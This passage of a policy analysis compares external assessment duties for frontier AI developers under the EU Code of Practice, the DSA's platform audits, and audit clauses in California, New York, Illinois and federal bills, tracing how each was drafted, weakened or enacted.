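Companies mostly argued that outside assessment should be optional. Boniface de Champris of the technology lobby group CCIA told Euronews (2025) that the third draft still contained "burdensome external risk assessments". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, makes a more detailed case. It cites Recital 114 of the AI Act, which allows internal or external testing. It also argues that compulsory outside assessment would use up limited risk-management resources without a clear benefit, because there are few expert assessors and no established criteria for judging whether their tests are valid.

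The paper proposed that the Code encourage, rather than require, outside assessment, and only when the model posed additional risk, the provider lacked expertise, and a qualified assessor was available. The largest developers employ their own specialists in most of these risks, so the Code would rarely have encouraged them to use an outside assessor.

The legal objection has some force, because in December the chairs had relied on Recital 114 to explain why outside assessment was appropriate only in certain cases. By July outside assessment was the default, with two exceptions, which is harder to reconcile with the recital. But a provider that thinks the evaluator duty goes too far can decline to sign the code and show in another way that it complies with Article 55.

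Civil society groups wanted a firm duty. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which had called for third-party assessment during the AI Act negotiations, thought the third draft had considerably weakened the safeguards overall, but it welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. Küsters, in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, found the role of external evaluations still unclear.

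The clearest reference to the DSA is in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025). Lisa Soder works at the think tank Interface and Amin Oueslati at The Future Society, a non-profit. They wanted independent outside evaluators to test general-purpose models and review providers' risk management before release. They compared internal testing to letting providers write and grade their own exams, and cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as companies whose internal checks had failed.

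They answered the argument that the field was too young by pointing to the DSA, which they called a "particularly powerful analogy" because the EU requires yearly outside scrutiny of very large platforms even though the technology is sensitive and the assessors are new to the work. Auditors did come forward once the DSA required audits, which partly supports their argument. It is less clear that this would happen with model evaluations. Accounting firms could adapt their existing methods to check a platform's compliance, but testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon takes specialists whom such firms do not usually employ.

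Soder and Oueslati also argued for independent assessment on economic grounds. A car manufacturer can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small European company that builds a product on a large developer's model has to accept the developer's terms. The small company would learn more about the model's reliability from an independent assessment than it could find out by itself. The cost would fall on a few companies that already spend millions or billions on training.

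They proposed a single exemption, for providers that could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. The third draft had suggested a public call of at least two weeks, and the final text suggests 20 business days, or four working weeks. The chairs may have taken up the proposal, but they did not name a source, and four weeks is an obvious figure to choose.

In the second draft, the chairs explained that they had adopted the term "management body", meaning a company's top decision-making organ, in line with Article 41 of the DSA. That article requires very large platforms to have an independent compliance function. The final chapter still defines the term. The chairs did not mention the DSA's audit when they explained their changes to the outside-assessment clauses, in December and again in March.

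The chairs drew their approach to auditing from the accounting and audit profession. The second and third drafts refer to the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors, which separates the managers who take risks from the staff who monitor those risks and from the internal auditors who check both. The third draft also gives the Institute's audit standards as an example of good practice. The written record therefore shows that the chairs borrowed a little from the DSA on company governance and more from corporate auditing. It contains no sign that they modelled the evaluator duty on Article 37 of the DSA.

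### How a provider decides whether it needs an evaluator

Appendix 3.5 of the final chapter contains the duty, and Appendix 2 defines one of the exceptions. A signatory goes through the following steps before it releases a model:

1. It lists the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The signatory adds any others that it identifies.
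2. For each risk, it determines whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model. If so, it needs no outside evaluator for that risk.
3. For the remaining risks, it looks for qualified independent evaluators, starting early, and promptly notifies those it identifies.
4. If it finds them, they evaluate the model in addition to the company's own staff.
5. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

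The exception in step 2 applies only if the reference model was on the market before the chapter was published, or has been through the Code's full risk process and the AI Office has received its Model Report. The signatory must also know the model well, which the chapter assumes for the signatory's own models, and have no reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to pass three tests against the reference. The signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. And it must have no known difference, such as in its design or safeguards, that could be expected to make the risk materially greater. The signatory has to leave a margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. If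 a reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

The Code thus allows a model that no outsider has ever tested to serve as the reference. Any model released before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's process. A later model can also qualify if its provider looked for an outside evaluator and found none. A provider could in principle also compare each model with its immediate predecessor, so that small increases in risk add up over several releases. The exception is sensible for minor updates, since a new evaluation of an almost unchanged model would reveal little. But the provider makes the comparison itself, and the AI Office usually sees the justification only when the model reaches the market.

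The Code defines the search in step 3 fairly loosely. It gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an early search effort, not as a minimum. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience in testing models, adequate information security and, if it needs access to confidential information, a commitment to protect it. A provider may therefore turn away a skilled evaluator who refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement. In March, the chairs had written that a provider could do this even if that left it without a qualified assessor.

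### An example

Suppose a company released a model in March, after completing the Code's full process and sending its report to the AI Office, and plans to release a successor at the end of September. The new model is much better at programming and can work for longer without supervision. It scores no higher than the March model on benchmarks for dangerous biology and chemistry and for persuasion, and the company foresees no new way for it to cause harm in those areas.

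The company can use the March model as its reference for weapons and manipulation, so it needs no outside evaluator for either. It does need evaluators for cyberattacks and loss of control, because the new abilities are directly relevant to both. On 1 June it publishes a call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days. Two qualified firms apply for the cyberattack tests, and the company hires one. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, so the search and the tests take at least eight weeks in total, not counting contract negotiations.

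For loss of control, the only applicant is not qualified because it cannot protect the model against theft. The company may go ahead with its own tests, but must treat the result as less certain. Suppose its safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set score on certain long tasks done without supervision. If the new model scores far below that limit, the missing evaluator will probably make no difference. If it scores just below, the added uncertainty may be a reason to treat the limit as reached, and the company must then add safeguards or restrict the release. The chapter gives no formula for weighing this uncertainty, so two companies with the same result could decide differently.

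The company must explain in its Model Report why it chose the cyberattack evaluator. A signatory must also provide a justification "if no independent external evaluator was involved", which could mean none for a particular risk or none at all. The duty to use an outside evaluator applies risk by risk, so the justification should too, but the company could argue that having one evaluator means it doesn't need to justify having none for other risks.

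After the release, the company has to give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, to study the risks of cyberattacks and loss of control. Researchers could then find loss-of-control problems that nobody outside the company had looked for before September, although customers would already be using the model.

The company may need outside evaluators again later. It must update the Model Report if something undermines its reasons for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it must also update the report at least every six months, unless they have not changed or another exemption applies. It does not have to repeat parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. Outsiders could therefore test a model that changes often more than once a year, which is how often the DSA requires audits, but they might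 never retest a model that stays the same.

### Other outside review in the chapter

The closest thing to a DSA audit in the chapter is a company's self-assessment. A signatory must assess whether its safety framework is adequate and whether it has followed it, at least every 12 months after placing a model on the market and sooner if there is reason to doubt either. The assessment must include any breaches since the last one and the reasons for them. The chairs dropped the check on past adherence from the third draft because providers complained of paperwork, then restored it in July. A DSA auditor would look at much the same things, but the chapter lets the company use its own employees.

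The clause on internal responsibilities requires a signatory to make someone responsible for giving its board, or a similar independent body, assurance that its risk management is adequate. The assurance is internal and, "as appropriate", external, and the chapter mentions third-party auditors, if available, as possible providers. A company could hire an audit firm under this clause, and the result would be a third-party audit in the usual sense. But it can also decide that its own audit department is enough.

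A separate provision on security requires signatories to protect unreleased models against theft. If their internal expertise is inadequate, the chapter calls for regular independent reviews of whether the protection works. As with evaluators, a company does not need outside reviewers if it considers its own staff competent. The chapter also calls for frequent simulated attacks and for rewards to members of the public who report weaknesses, as appropriate to the risk. A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim if it justifies the change in its Model Report.

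AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed the evaluator duty as an answer to longstanding concerns. But the Code's safety chapter makes auditors optional, so outsiders still learn mainly from the company whether it follows its own framework.

### Signatories and their practice

Most of the large Western developers signed the whole Code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has not accepted the Code's duty to look for outside evaluators.

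OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the AI Act's duties began to apply. Its system card, a public document describing the model's tests and risks, reports work by several outside organisations. These included METR, which measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research, which tests for deceptive behaviour. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published the following month, reports tests by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

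These disclosures are only weak evidence that the Code changed anything, because both companies had worked with outside testers before it existed. The Commission had also said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year even if they had not yet implemented every commitment.

Readers of a system card usually cannot tell whether its developer followed Appendix 3.5, because they would need to know which systemic risks the developer identified, which of them an evaluator tested and which exception the developer used for the rest. This information belongs in the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. Signatories have to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms, but the chapter does not require it to explain why the developer did not use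 an evaluator. In contrast, a platform has to publish its DSA audit report, except for confidential passages.

The exceptions may matter more as the number of providers grows. According to a statement by the chairs, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might exceed the AI Act's computing threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better criterion, and to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years. If the threshold stays where it is and the supply of evaluators does not keep up, more signatories will be able to report that they looked for an evaluator and could not find one.

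## How audit duties were dropped in California and New York and enacted in Illinois

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois have all drafted requirements for yearly third-party audits of frontier AI developers, but only Illinois has enacted one. California's legislature passed an audit requirement in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. In 2025 the legislature added a weaker requirement to another bill, then removed it seven weeks later. New York's legislators removed theirs before they voted on the bill.

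### SB 1047 in California

SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. Its audit duty changed substantially between June and August 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a June hearing, describes amendments that would have required a developer to get a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor before using or releasing such a model. The duty would have started in 2028, and a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have accredited the auditors. The process would have been much like certification for medical devices, which manufacturers can't sell until an approved outsider has signed.

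By the end of August, the certificate had been removed. The text that both houses passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), instead required developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2026. The auditor would have checked compliance with the bill's safety duties, such as protecting the model from theft, being able to shut it down and following a written safety protocol (the bill's term for a safety framework). It would also have assessed the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority. A developer could have released a model without waiting for the audit.

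This version was much closer to a DSA audit. The company would have hired the auditor, who would have judged its conduct against duties in the law, some of them very broad. SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. An auditor would have had to decide what reasonable care meant for a frontier model, just as a DSA auditor must interpret a platform's broad duty to mitigate its risks.

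Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, for reasons that had little to do with audits. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. He agreed that the state should require safety protocols and punish companies that broke the rules.

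### SB 53 and its audit clause

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy came out in June 2025, and Wiener based SB 53 on it. SB 53 passed the Senate 37 to 0. The 8 July version, which went to the Assembly's privacy committee, had no audit duty.

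The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added an audit requirement to SB 53, with Wiener's agreement. The committee's staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025), contains the full clause. From 1 January 2030, a large developer would have had to hire an independent auditor at least once a year. The auditor would have reported whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and where the protocol was too unclear to determine compliance. The developer would have had to provide whatever materials the auditor reasonably needed.

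The audit proposed in SB 53 was much weaker than the one in SB 1047. The auditor would have checked the company only against its own promises, because the bill imposed no duty of care, and audits would have started four years later. SB 1047 required the developer to publish a redacted report, while under SB 53 the auditor would have sent a summary to the state's Attorney General and the public would have seen only an anonymised digest.

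The audit clause was gone by 2 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of that day's text, no longer lists audits among the bill's provisions. A later California Legislature analysis, of the 5 September text, lists the omission of audits among "recent amendments", but that list must cover both rounds of changes, because it also includes the higher revenue threshold of $500 million, which was already in the 2 September text.

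According to the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy, the Assembly's Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills for their cost to the state, put SB 53 on its suspense file on 20 August and approved it with amendments on 29 August. The suspense file holds expensive bills for a later decision. The amendments entered the text on 2 September. The committee therefore most likely removed the audit clause during its review.

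Legislative staff recorded the change without giving a reason. Developers would have hired the auditors and the state would only have received summaries, so saving public money is not a convincing explanation. Legislators may have dropped the audit requirement as part of a general softening of the bill. The amendments made by 5 September also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let companies keep their risk assessments of internal models from the public. *AI Audits*, a September 2025 research memo that compares state bills with the EU's Code of Practice, suggests that legislators in several states removed audits to help their bills pass. That is plausible in California, where the governor had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier.

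Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. A large developer must state in its report on each new model whether third parties took part in the risk assessments, but it does not have to use any.

### The RAISE Act in New York

Published accounts disagree about whether New York's legislature passed an audit requirement. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), an article on the Illinois law, reports that New York "initially passed" one and that it was dropped after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. The California committee also believed in July 2025 that the RAISE Act, which had just passed both houses, included independent audits. If they were right, the legislature and Governor Hochul would have dropped the requirement during their talks in the second half of 2025.

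The bill's version history contradicts this. *AI Audits* found an audit duty in version A6453-A, along with a review of internal controls and a certification signed by the lead auditor, both of which were also in SB 1047. The next version, A6453-B, had no audit duty. *AI Audits* identified A6453-B as the current text in September 2025, three months after the legislature passed the bill and before the governor acted on it. The legislature must therefore have passed A6453-B in June, without the audit duty. The California committee's footnote links to "amendment A", which explains its mistake.

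The mistake influenced California's legislators, who added an audit clause partly to match a New York provision that New York's legislators had already deleted. The committee's staff called the audit arguably the most significant difference between SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and cited that act's passage as a sign of how important auditing might be.

The bill that passed in June 2025 replaced the audit with records that an outsider could check. Developers would have had to publish a safety protocol, review it every year and keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. They would also have had to report safety incidents within 72 hours. But the bill did not provide for anyone to inspect the records unless the state asked for them.

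The amended law does not require audits either. Cooley notes that it requires large developers to file details about themselves with the state, name responsible contacts and pay towards the cost of running the scheme. Stern may be right about industry's influence on the later talks, but the audit clause had already been dropped from the bill by then.

### SB 315 in Illinois

HB 3506, a 2025 Illinois bill that preceded SB 315, would have required a yearly audit of each developer's compliance with its own safety protocol. Michigan's HB 4668, introduced in June 2025, was very similar. Neither bill became law.

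SB 315 passed near the end of the 2026 session by a large margin, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed it although the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers.

The audit duty applies only to large frontier developers. The thresholds are the same as in California, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must report serious incidents and publish basic information about new models, but they do not need a safety framework or an auditor. The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The harm must arise in certain ways, such as through expert-level help with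 a weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 at the earliest, and a company that qualifies later has 90 days before the duty applies. For example, a company that has trained a frontier model and whose yearly revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 qualifies at the start of 2029 and must begin yearly audits around 1 April. The auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, including whether it follows its published framework.

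Levi and colleagues say the duty to have a framework also begins on 1 January 2028. An auditor hired that month would have almost no record of compliance with the Illinois framework rules to examine. This may matter little, because California has required the same companies to publish and follow frameworks since January 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed SB 315. OpenAI called the emerging group of similar state laws "reverse federalism" and presented it as the basis for a national standard. Anthropic did not explain its support for audits when it endorsed SB 53, which had already lost its audit clause. In its letter to the California legislature, however, it argued for binding rules in general, on the grounds that competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes unless the law held them all to the same requirements. A company that already keeps its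 promises loses little from an audit, and its competitors have to pay for one too.

The trade groups NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. They argued that the audit was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or accepted safety standards.

### The arguments over a mandatory audit

Supporters argue that outsiders can't tell from a published safety framework whether the company keeps the promises in it. The California committee's staff wrote that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams and expect complete honesty, a comparison that Soder and Oueslati had also used in their European paper. *AI Audits* adds that regulators, customers and insurers are more likely to believe an independent finding, and that an audit gives a company's own board a clear list of gaps to fix.

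The committee drew much of its argument from the working group's report, which used the energy industry as a warning. Energy companies had run simulations that predicted serious long-term harms but kept the results in internal documents. The working group argued that outside assessment could have given policymakers reliable evidence earlier.

However, the working group was mostly arguing for outside testing of models. It praised third-party evaluation because thousands of people could take part, with more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff and no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. An audit firm that a developer hires offers none of these advantages. The working group classed evaluators under contract as "second-party", as Hartmann and colleagues do with DSA auditors. The report therefore supports the committee's general point that developers should not be the only judges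 of their own work, but it only weakly supports the particular audit requirement that the committee wrote.

Some supporters of verification do not think auditors have to do it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose writers include Cuéllar, describes SB 53 as a law under which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies check their claims. It also says California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment system. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

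A state can punish a false statement only if it finds out about it. Whistleblowers and incident reports will reveal some breaches, but *AI Audits* warns that regulators may have to reconstruct events afterwards from poor records. It cites the reliability rules for American power grids after the 2003 blackout and European car emissions tests after the Volkswagen scandal, where governments moved from companies' own certification to independent checks. These examples are good evidence that self-certification can fail badly, but weaker evidence for audits by a firm that the company hires, since a regulator or a testing laboratory can also do independent checks.

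People who commented on the working group's draft in March 2025 doubted that there were enough qualified assessors, and the Illinois trade groups later made the same objection. The California committee replied that government can help create a market that serves the public, and that a start in 2030 would give auditors four years to prepare. Stern makes a similar argument about the 18 months between the signing of SB 315 and the first audits, and expects the law to speed up the growth of auditing expertise.

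Firms may well offer audits once the law requires them, as they did under the DSA, but they will have to compete with developers for people who understand frontier models. Legislators evidently had no firm view of how long the market would take to grow. SB 1047 as passed allowed 16 months, SB 53 more than four years, and SB 315 about a year and a half.

Stern answers the objection that standards are missing by noting that the Illinois audit is modest. The auditor checks whether a company follows its framework, not whether the model is safe, so disputes over safety benchmarks need not stop the work. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology's overview of American proposals, warns that it is very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Stern's point also answers much of this concern, because the problem is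 worse for model evaluations than for compliance audits.

However, a company can pass an audit by promising very little. Stern quotes a typical vague commitment, "we may also solicit external expert input", which a company can keep by doing nothing. The clause that California dropped would have partly addressed this by requiring the auditor to list passages that were too unclear to audit. Stern would go further and have other states set minimum standards for the frameworks.

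In the debate over SB 53, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce compared publishing detailed security practices to a bank putting the location of its cameras online. The letter was about published safety protocols, because the 8 July version of the bill had no audit clause yet, but the objection applies equally to published audit reports. The usual answer is to let companies redact. SB 1047 allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, public safety and confidential information, and gave the Attorney General the full report on request. *AI Audits*, which favours audits, concedes that laws without audit requirements pose less risk to trade secrets.

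Companies also have legal reasons to be wary of audits. Cooley advises clients that an audit report can become a roadmap for regulators and that its findings may be used as evidence in lawsuits. Supporters would say that exposing weaknesses is the purpose of an audit, but a company that fears lawsuits has a reason to dispute criticism with its auditor, which could make the published reports less frank.

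Chamber of Progress told the California legislature that SB 53's paperwork would divert resources from addressing real harms and burden start-ups. The revenue threshold resolves the concern about start-ups, because a company that earns more than $500 million a year can afford an auditor. Different rules in each state are a more serious problem for large companies. *AI Audits* proposes that a developer keep one set of documents for each model, based on the Model Report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice already send to the AI Office, and add whatever each state requires. This would reduce the work of preparing evidence but would not replace the audit.

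### Evidence of influence from the DSA

The California committee wrote that SB 53 drew inspiration from SB 1047, the EU AI Act and the working group's report in deciding which developers to cover. The committee's section on auditing cites the working group, the energy industry, the RAISE Act and SB 1047, but does not mention the DSA. The working group passages that the committee relied on draw lessons from the energy and tobacco industries and refer to the AI Act on computing thresholds.

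Platforms published their first DSA audit reports in November 2024, after the veto of SB 1047. California's drafters could therefore have read Article 37 and the audit regulation when they wrote the state's first audit clause, but they could not have seen how the audits worked.

The wording of the clauses provides more evidence, because the American bills borrowed heavily from one another.

| Bill | When | What the auditor would judge | Outcome |
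|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California), June 2024 | Before use or release, from 2028 | Compliance with the bill | Replaced by a yearly audit |
| SB 1047, as passed | Yearly from 2026 | Compliance with the bill's safety duties; internal controls | Vetoed, September 2024 |
| RAISE Act (New York), version A | Yearly | Compliance with the bill; internal controls | Audit removed before the June 2025 vote |
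| HB 3506 (Illinois) and HB 4668 (Michigan), 2025 | Yearly from 2026 | Compliance with the developer's own protocol; unclear passages | Not enacted |
| SB 53 (California), July 2025 | Yearly from 2030 | Compliance with the developer's own protocol; unclear passages | Audit removed by 2 September 2025 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly from 2028 | Compliance with the law; internal controls | Signed, July 2026 |

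California's July 2025 clause closely matches the Illinois and Michigan bills of the same year. All three required the auditor to look for passages in the protocol that were too unclear to audit. California and Michigan also required the audit team to include an expert in corporate compliance and one in the safety of foundation models. Such specific matches suggest a common template.

SB 315 appears to combine provisions from these earlier bills. Like SB 1047, it requires an assessment of internal controls and recommendations for improvement, and it makes the developer keep the report for the life of the model plus five years. That retention period is unusual enough to be good evidence of copying, either directly or through another bill. SB 53's clause also addresses "substantial" compliance, and both SB 53 and the Michigan bill require technical expertise in model safety. Illinois legislators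 could have written the whole audit duty from American drafts without looking at a European law.

The wording of the state bills shows more influence from financial auditing than from the DSA. The California clause of July 2025 required the auditor's summary to "fairly present, in all material respects" the outcome of the audit, and American accountants use almost the same words when they certify a company's accounts. The reference to "generally accepted auditing standards" in SB 315 also comes from accountancy. Neither California clause contains the more unusual parts of a DSA audit, which are a check on commitments under voluntary codes and a duty to justify in writing every recommendation that the company rejects.

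The law firm Cooley describes the audit requirement in Illinois's SB 315 as part of a trend that also includes the DSA and South Carolina's age-appropriate design code, a state law on online services for children. Cooley made this comparison after SB 315 passed and does not claim that Illinois legislators used the DSA. Illinois could also have taken the idea from platform regulation in another state, such as South Carolina.

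The DSA may still have had an indirect effect, for example through advocates or company lawyers who knew both systems. But no committee analysis or bill text discussed here records one, and the American sources are enough to explain what the clauses contain.

### Federal proposals in 2026

Members of Congress have also proposed outside checks on frontier developers, but none of their proposals had become law by early December 2026. In 2025, some members wanted to suspend state and local AI laws for ten years, but Congress removed the plan from a larger bill after objections from within the majority party and from defenders of states' rights.

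The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, is the closest to the Illinois approach. The version before Congress in September would have required the largest AI companies to have their models independently audited. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported on 15 September that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had endorsed the audit requirement at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. OpenAI had not previously backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment.

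Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Any auditor working under it would therefore probably have to audit developers against their own commitments, as in Illinois.

Two other proposals would have the government do the checking. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It is still a discussion draft, circulated for comment but not formally introduced, and has one Republican backer. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That is closer to SB 1047's abandoned certificate than to a yearly audit, except that the approval would come from the government.

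All three proposals would create a regulator within the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, so Illinois could keep its audit. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the Illinois audit duty would begin about six months earlier.

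## What is examined, and against which standard

A DSA auditor checks a platform's conduct over a whole year against duties that legislators wrote. An auditor in Illinois will also examine a company's conduct, but will check much of it against a safety framework the company wrote. An independent external evaluator under the EU's Code of Practice tests a model and has no reason to judge the company's conduct.

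| | What the outsider examines | Standard | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA audit | A platform's compliance with each DSA obligation and each commitment under a code of conduct | The DSA, measured with the help of the platform's own benchmarks | About a year, with no gap between audits |
| Code of Practice evaluation | One model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards | None for the company; the provider weighs the results against its own risk limits | Before release, and again after some changes |
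| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | A developer's compliance with the bill's safety duties, including its own protocol | The bill, and a protocol that had to meet the bill's duty of care | Yearly, with no dates fixed |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | A developer's compliance with Section 10 of the law, including its own framework | Section 10, and a framework that must cover ten topics | Yearly, with no dates fixed |

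### The wording of each rule

The European Commission's audit regulation allows no gap between audited periods. It also requires the auditor to record a breach that lasted for only part of the period, even if the platform has since complied. A platform therefore can't pass by correcting a breach just before the audit.

An evaluation under the Code is closer to a snapshot. The Code requires a full risk assessment "at least before placing the model on the market", and the evaluators' tests feed into it (Samwald et al.). The provider, not the evaluators, decides how much risk is too much. It sets risk tiers in its own framework, justifies them and describes the safeguards it would need at each tier. If an evaluator reports that a model completed 40% of a set of hacking tasks, the provider uses those tiers to decide whether that is acceptable.

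SB 1047, formally the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), would have required a yearly audit of "compliance with the requirements of this section". One requirement was to ensure that the developer's safety protocol was "implemented as written". The developer would have written the protocol, but the bill required it to specify protections that, if they worked, would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care. The protocol also had to be objective and detailed enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

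The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has similar wording for the audit but looser rules for the developer's framework. Section 10 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework. Because of the words "comply with", a developer that doesn't follow its own framework breaks state law. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The law sets no minimum for any of them. For instance, a developer could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it considers this useful.

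The audit covers everything in Section 10, which requires a developer to follow its framework, review it every year, publish a report with each new model and send the state a summary of risks from internal use, by default every three months. The developer must also avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in Section 15, so it appears to fall outside the audit. The drafters may have intended otherwise, because Section 17 lets a developer follow an equivalent federal standard instead only if that standard requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes the audit as one of compliance with the "AI framework requirements", which fits the narrower reading.

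The Illinois law requires a developer to hire an auditor "annually" but does not specify the period an audit must cover. Most auditors would probably choose twelve months, as they do with company accounts, but a developer and its auditor could agree on a shorter period or leave a gap between two audits, which the European rules forbid.

### How a platform's benchmarks become audit criteria

Article 10 of the audit regulation requires the auditor to define its criteria "on the basis of" the benchmarks and other information that the platform provides under Article 5. The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or deviations would reasonably affect its conclusion. It has to describe both in its report.

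Under the DSA, for example, platforms must decide users' complaints about moderation in a timely manner. According to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel's 2025 review of most of the first audit reports, Facebook defines this as within 72 hours. An auditor could adopt 72 hours as its criterion and allow, say, 5% of decisions to be late. It would then draw a representative sample of complaints, without letting Facebook influence the choice, and count how many were decided late. If 3% were late, Facebook would pass.

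But Facebook chose the 72-hour benchmark itself, and the regulation is unclear about whether an auditor may reject it. Under Recital 16, if an auditor finds that a platform complies according to its own benchmarks but has remarks about those benchmarks, the verdict should be "positive with comments". A weak benchmark therefore seems to lead to a comment, not a fail. Recital 24 suggests the opposite. When auditors check the protection of minors, they should work out what counts as "an appropriate and proportionate measure" on that particular service, and whether the platform's age checks are effective. They can't do this without forming their own view of what the law requires.

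Holznagel argues that auditors may use a platform's metrics but not its interpretation of the law, because Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA itself, not with the platform's reading of it. This is the better reading, because a regulation that supplements a law can't override it. But Recital 16 gives auditors who stuck to the benchmarks a reasonable excuse.

### What auditors must ask about risk

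Risk assessment and mitigation are the broadest DSA obligations, and the hardest to turn into criteria. The Commission therefore added specific questions. Under Article 13, on risk assessments, the auditor must analyse:

- how the platform identified its risks, including those specific to a country or language, and whether it did so appropriately;
- how it judged the probability and severity of each risk;
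- what information it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected;
- whether it assessed new features with a critical impact on the risks before launching them;
- whether it finished on time and kept the supporting documents for at least three years.

Under Article 14, which covers mitigation, the auditor must examine how the platform chose its measures and whether it had good grounds for leaving out any that the DSA lists. It must also judge whether the measures are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", partly by comparing how the platform addressed the risks before and after introducing them. For both articles, the auditor must examine how the compliance officers and top management were involved. It may also use other platforms' published reports, so it could notice that a video service has overlooked a risk its competitors take seriously.

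These questions concern both process and substance. An auditor can read documents and interview staff to establish how a platform estimated severity, but it must form an opinion about the risk itself to judge whether the estimate was appropriate.

### Holznagel's review of the first reports

Most of the large social media platforms hired one of the Big Four accounting firms for the first round of audits. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, and Deloitte audited LinkedIn. X, the exception, hired FTI Consulting. Holznagel found the accounting firms' reports long, repetitive and "not very ambitious", and described five main weaknesses.

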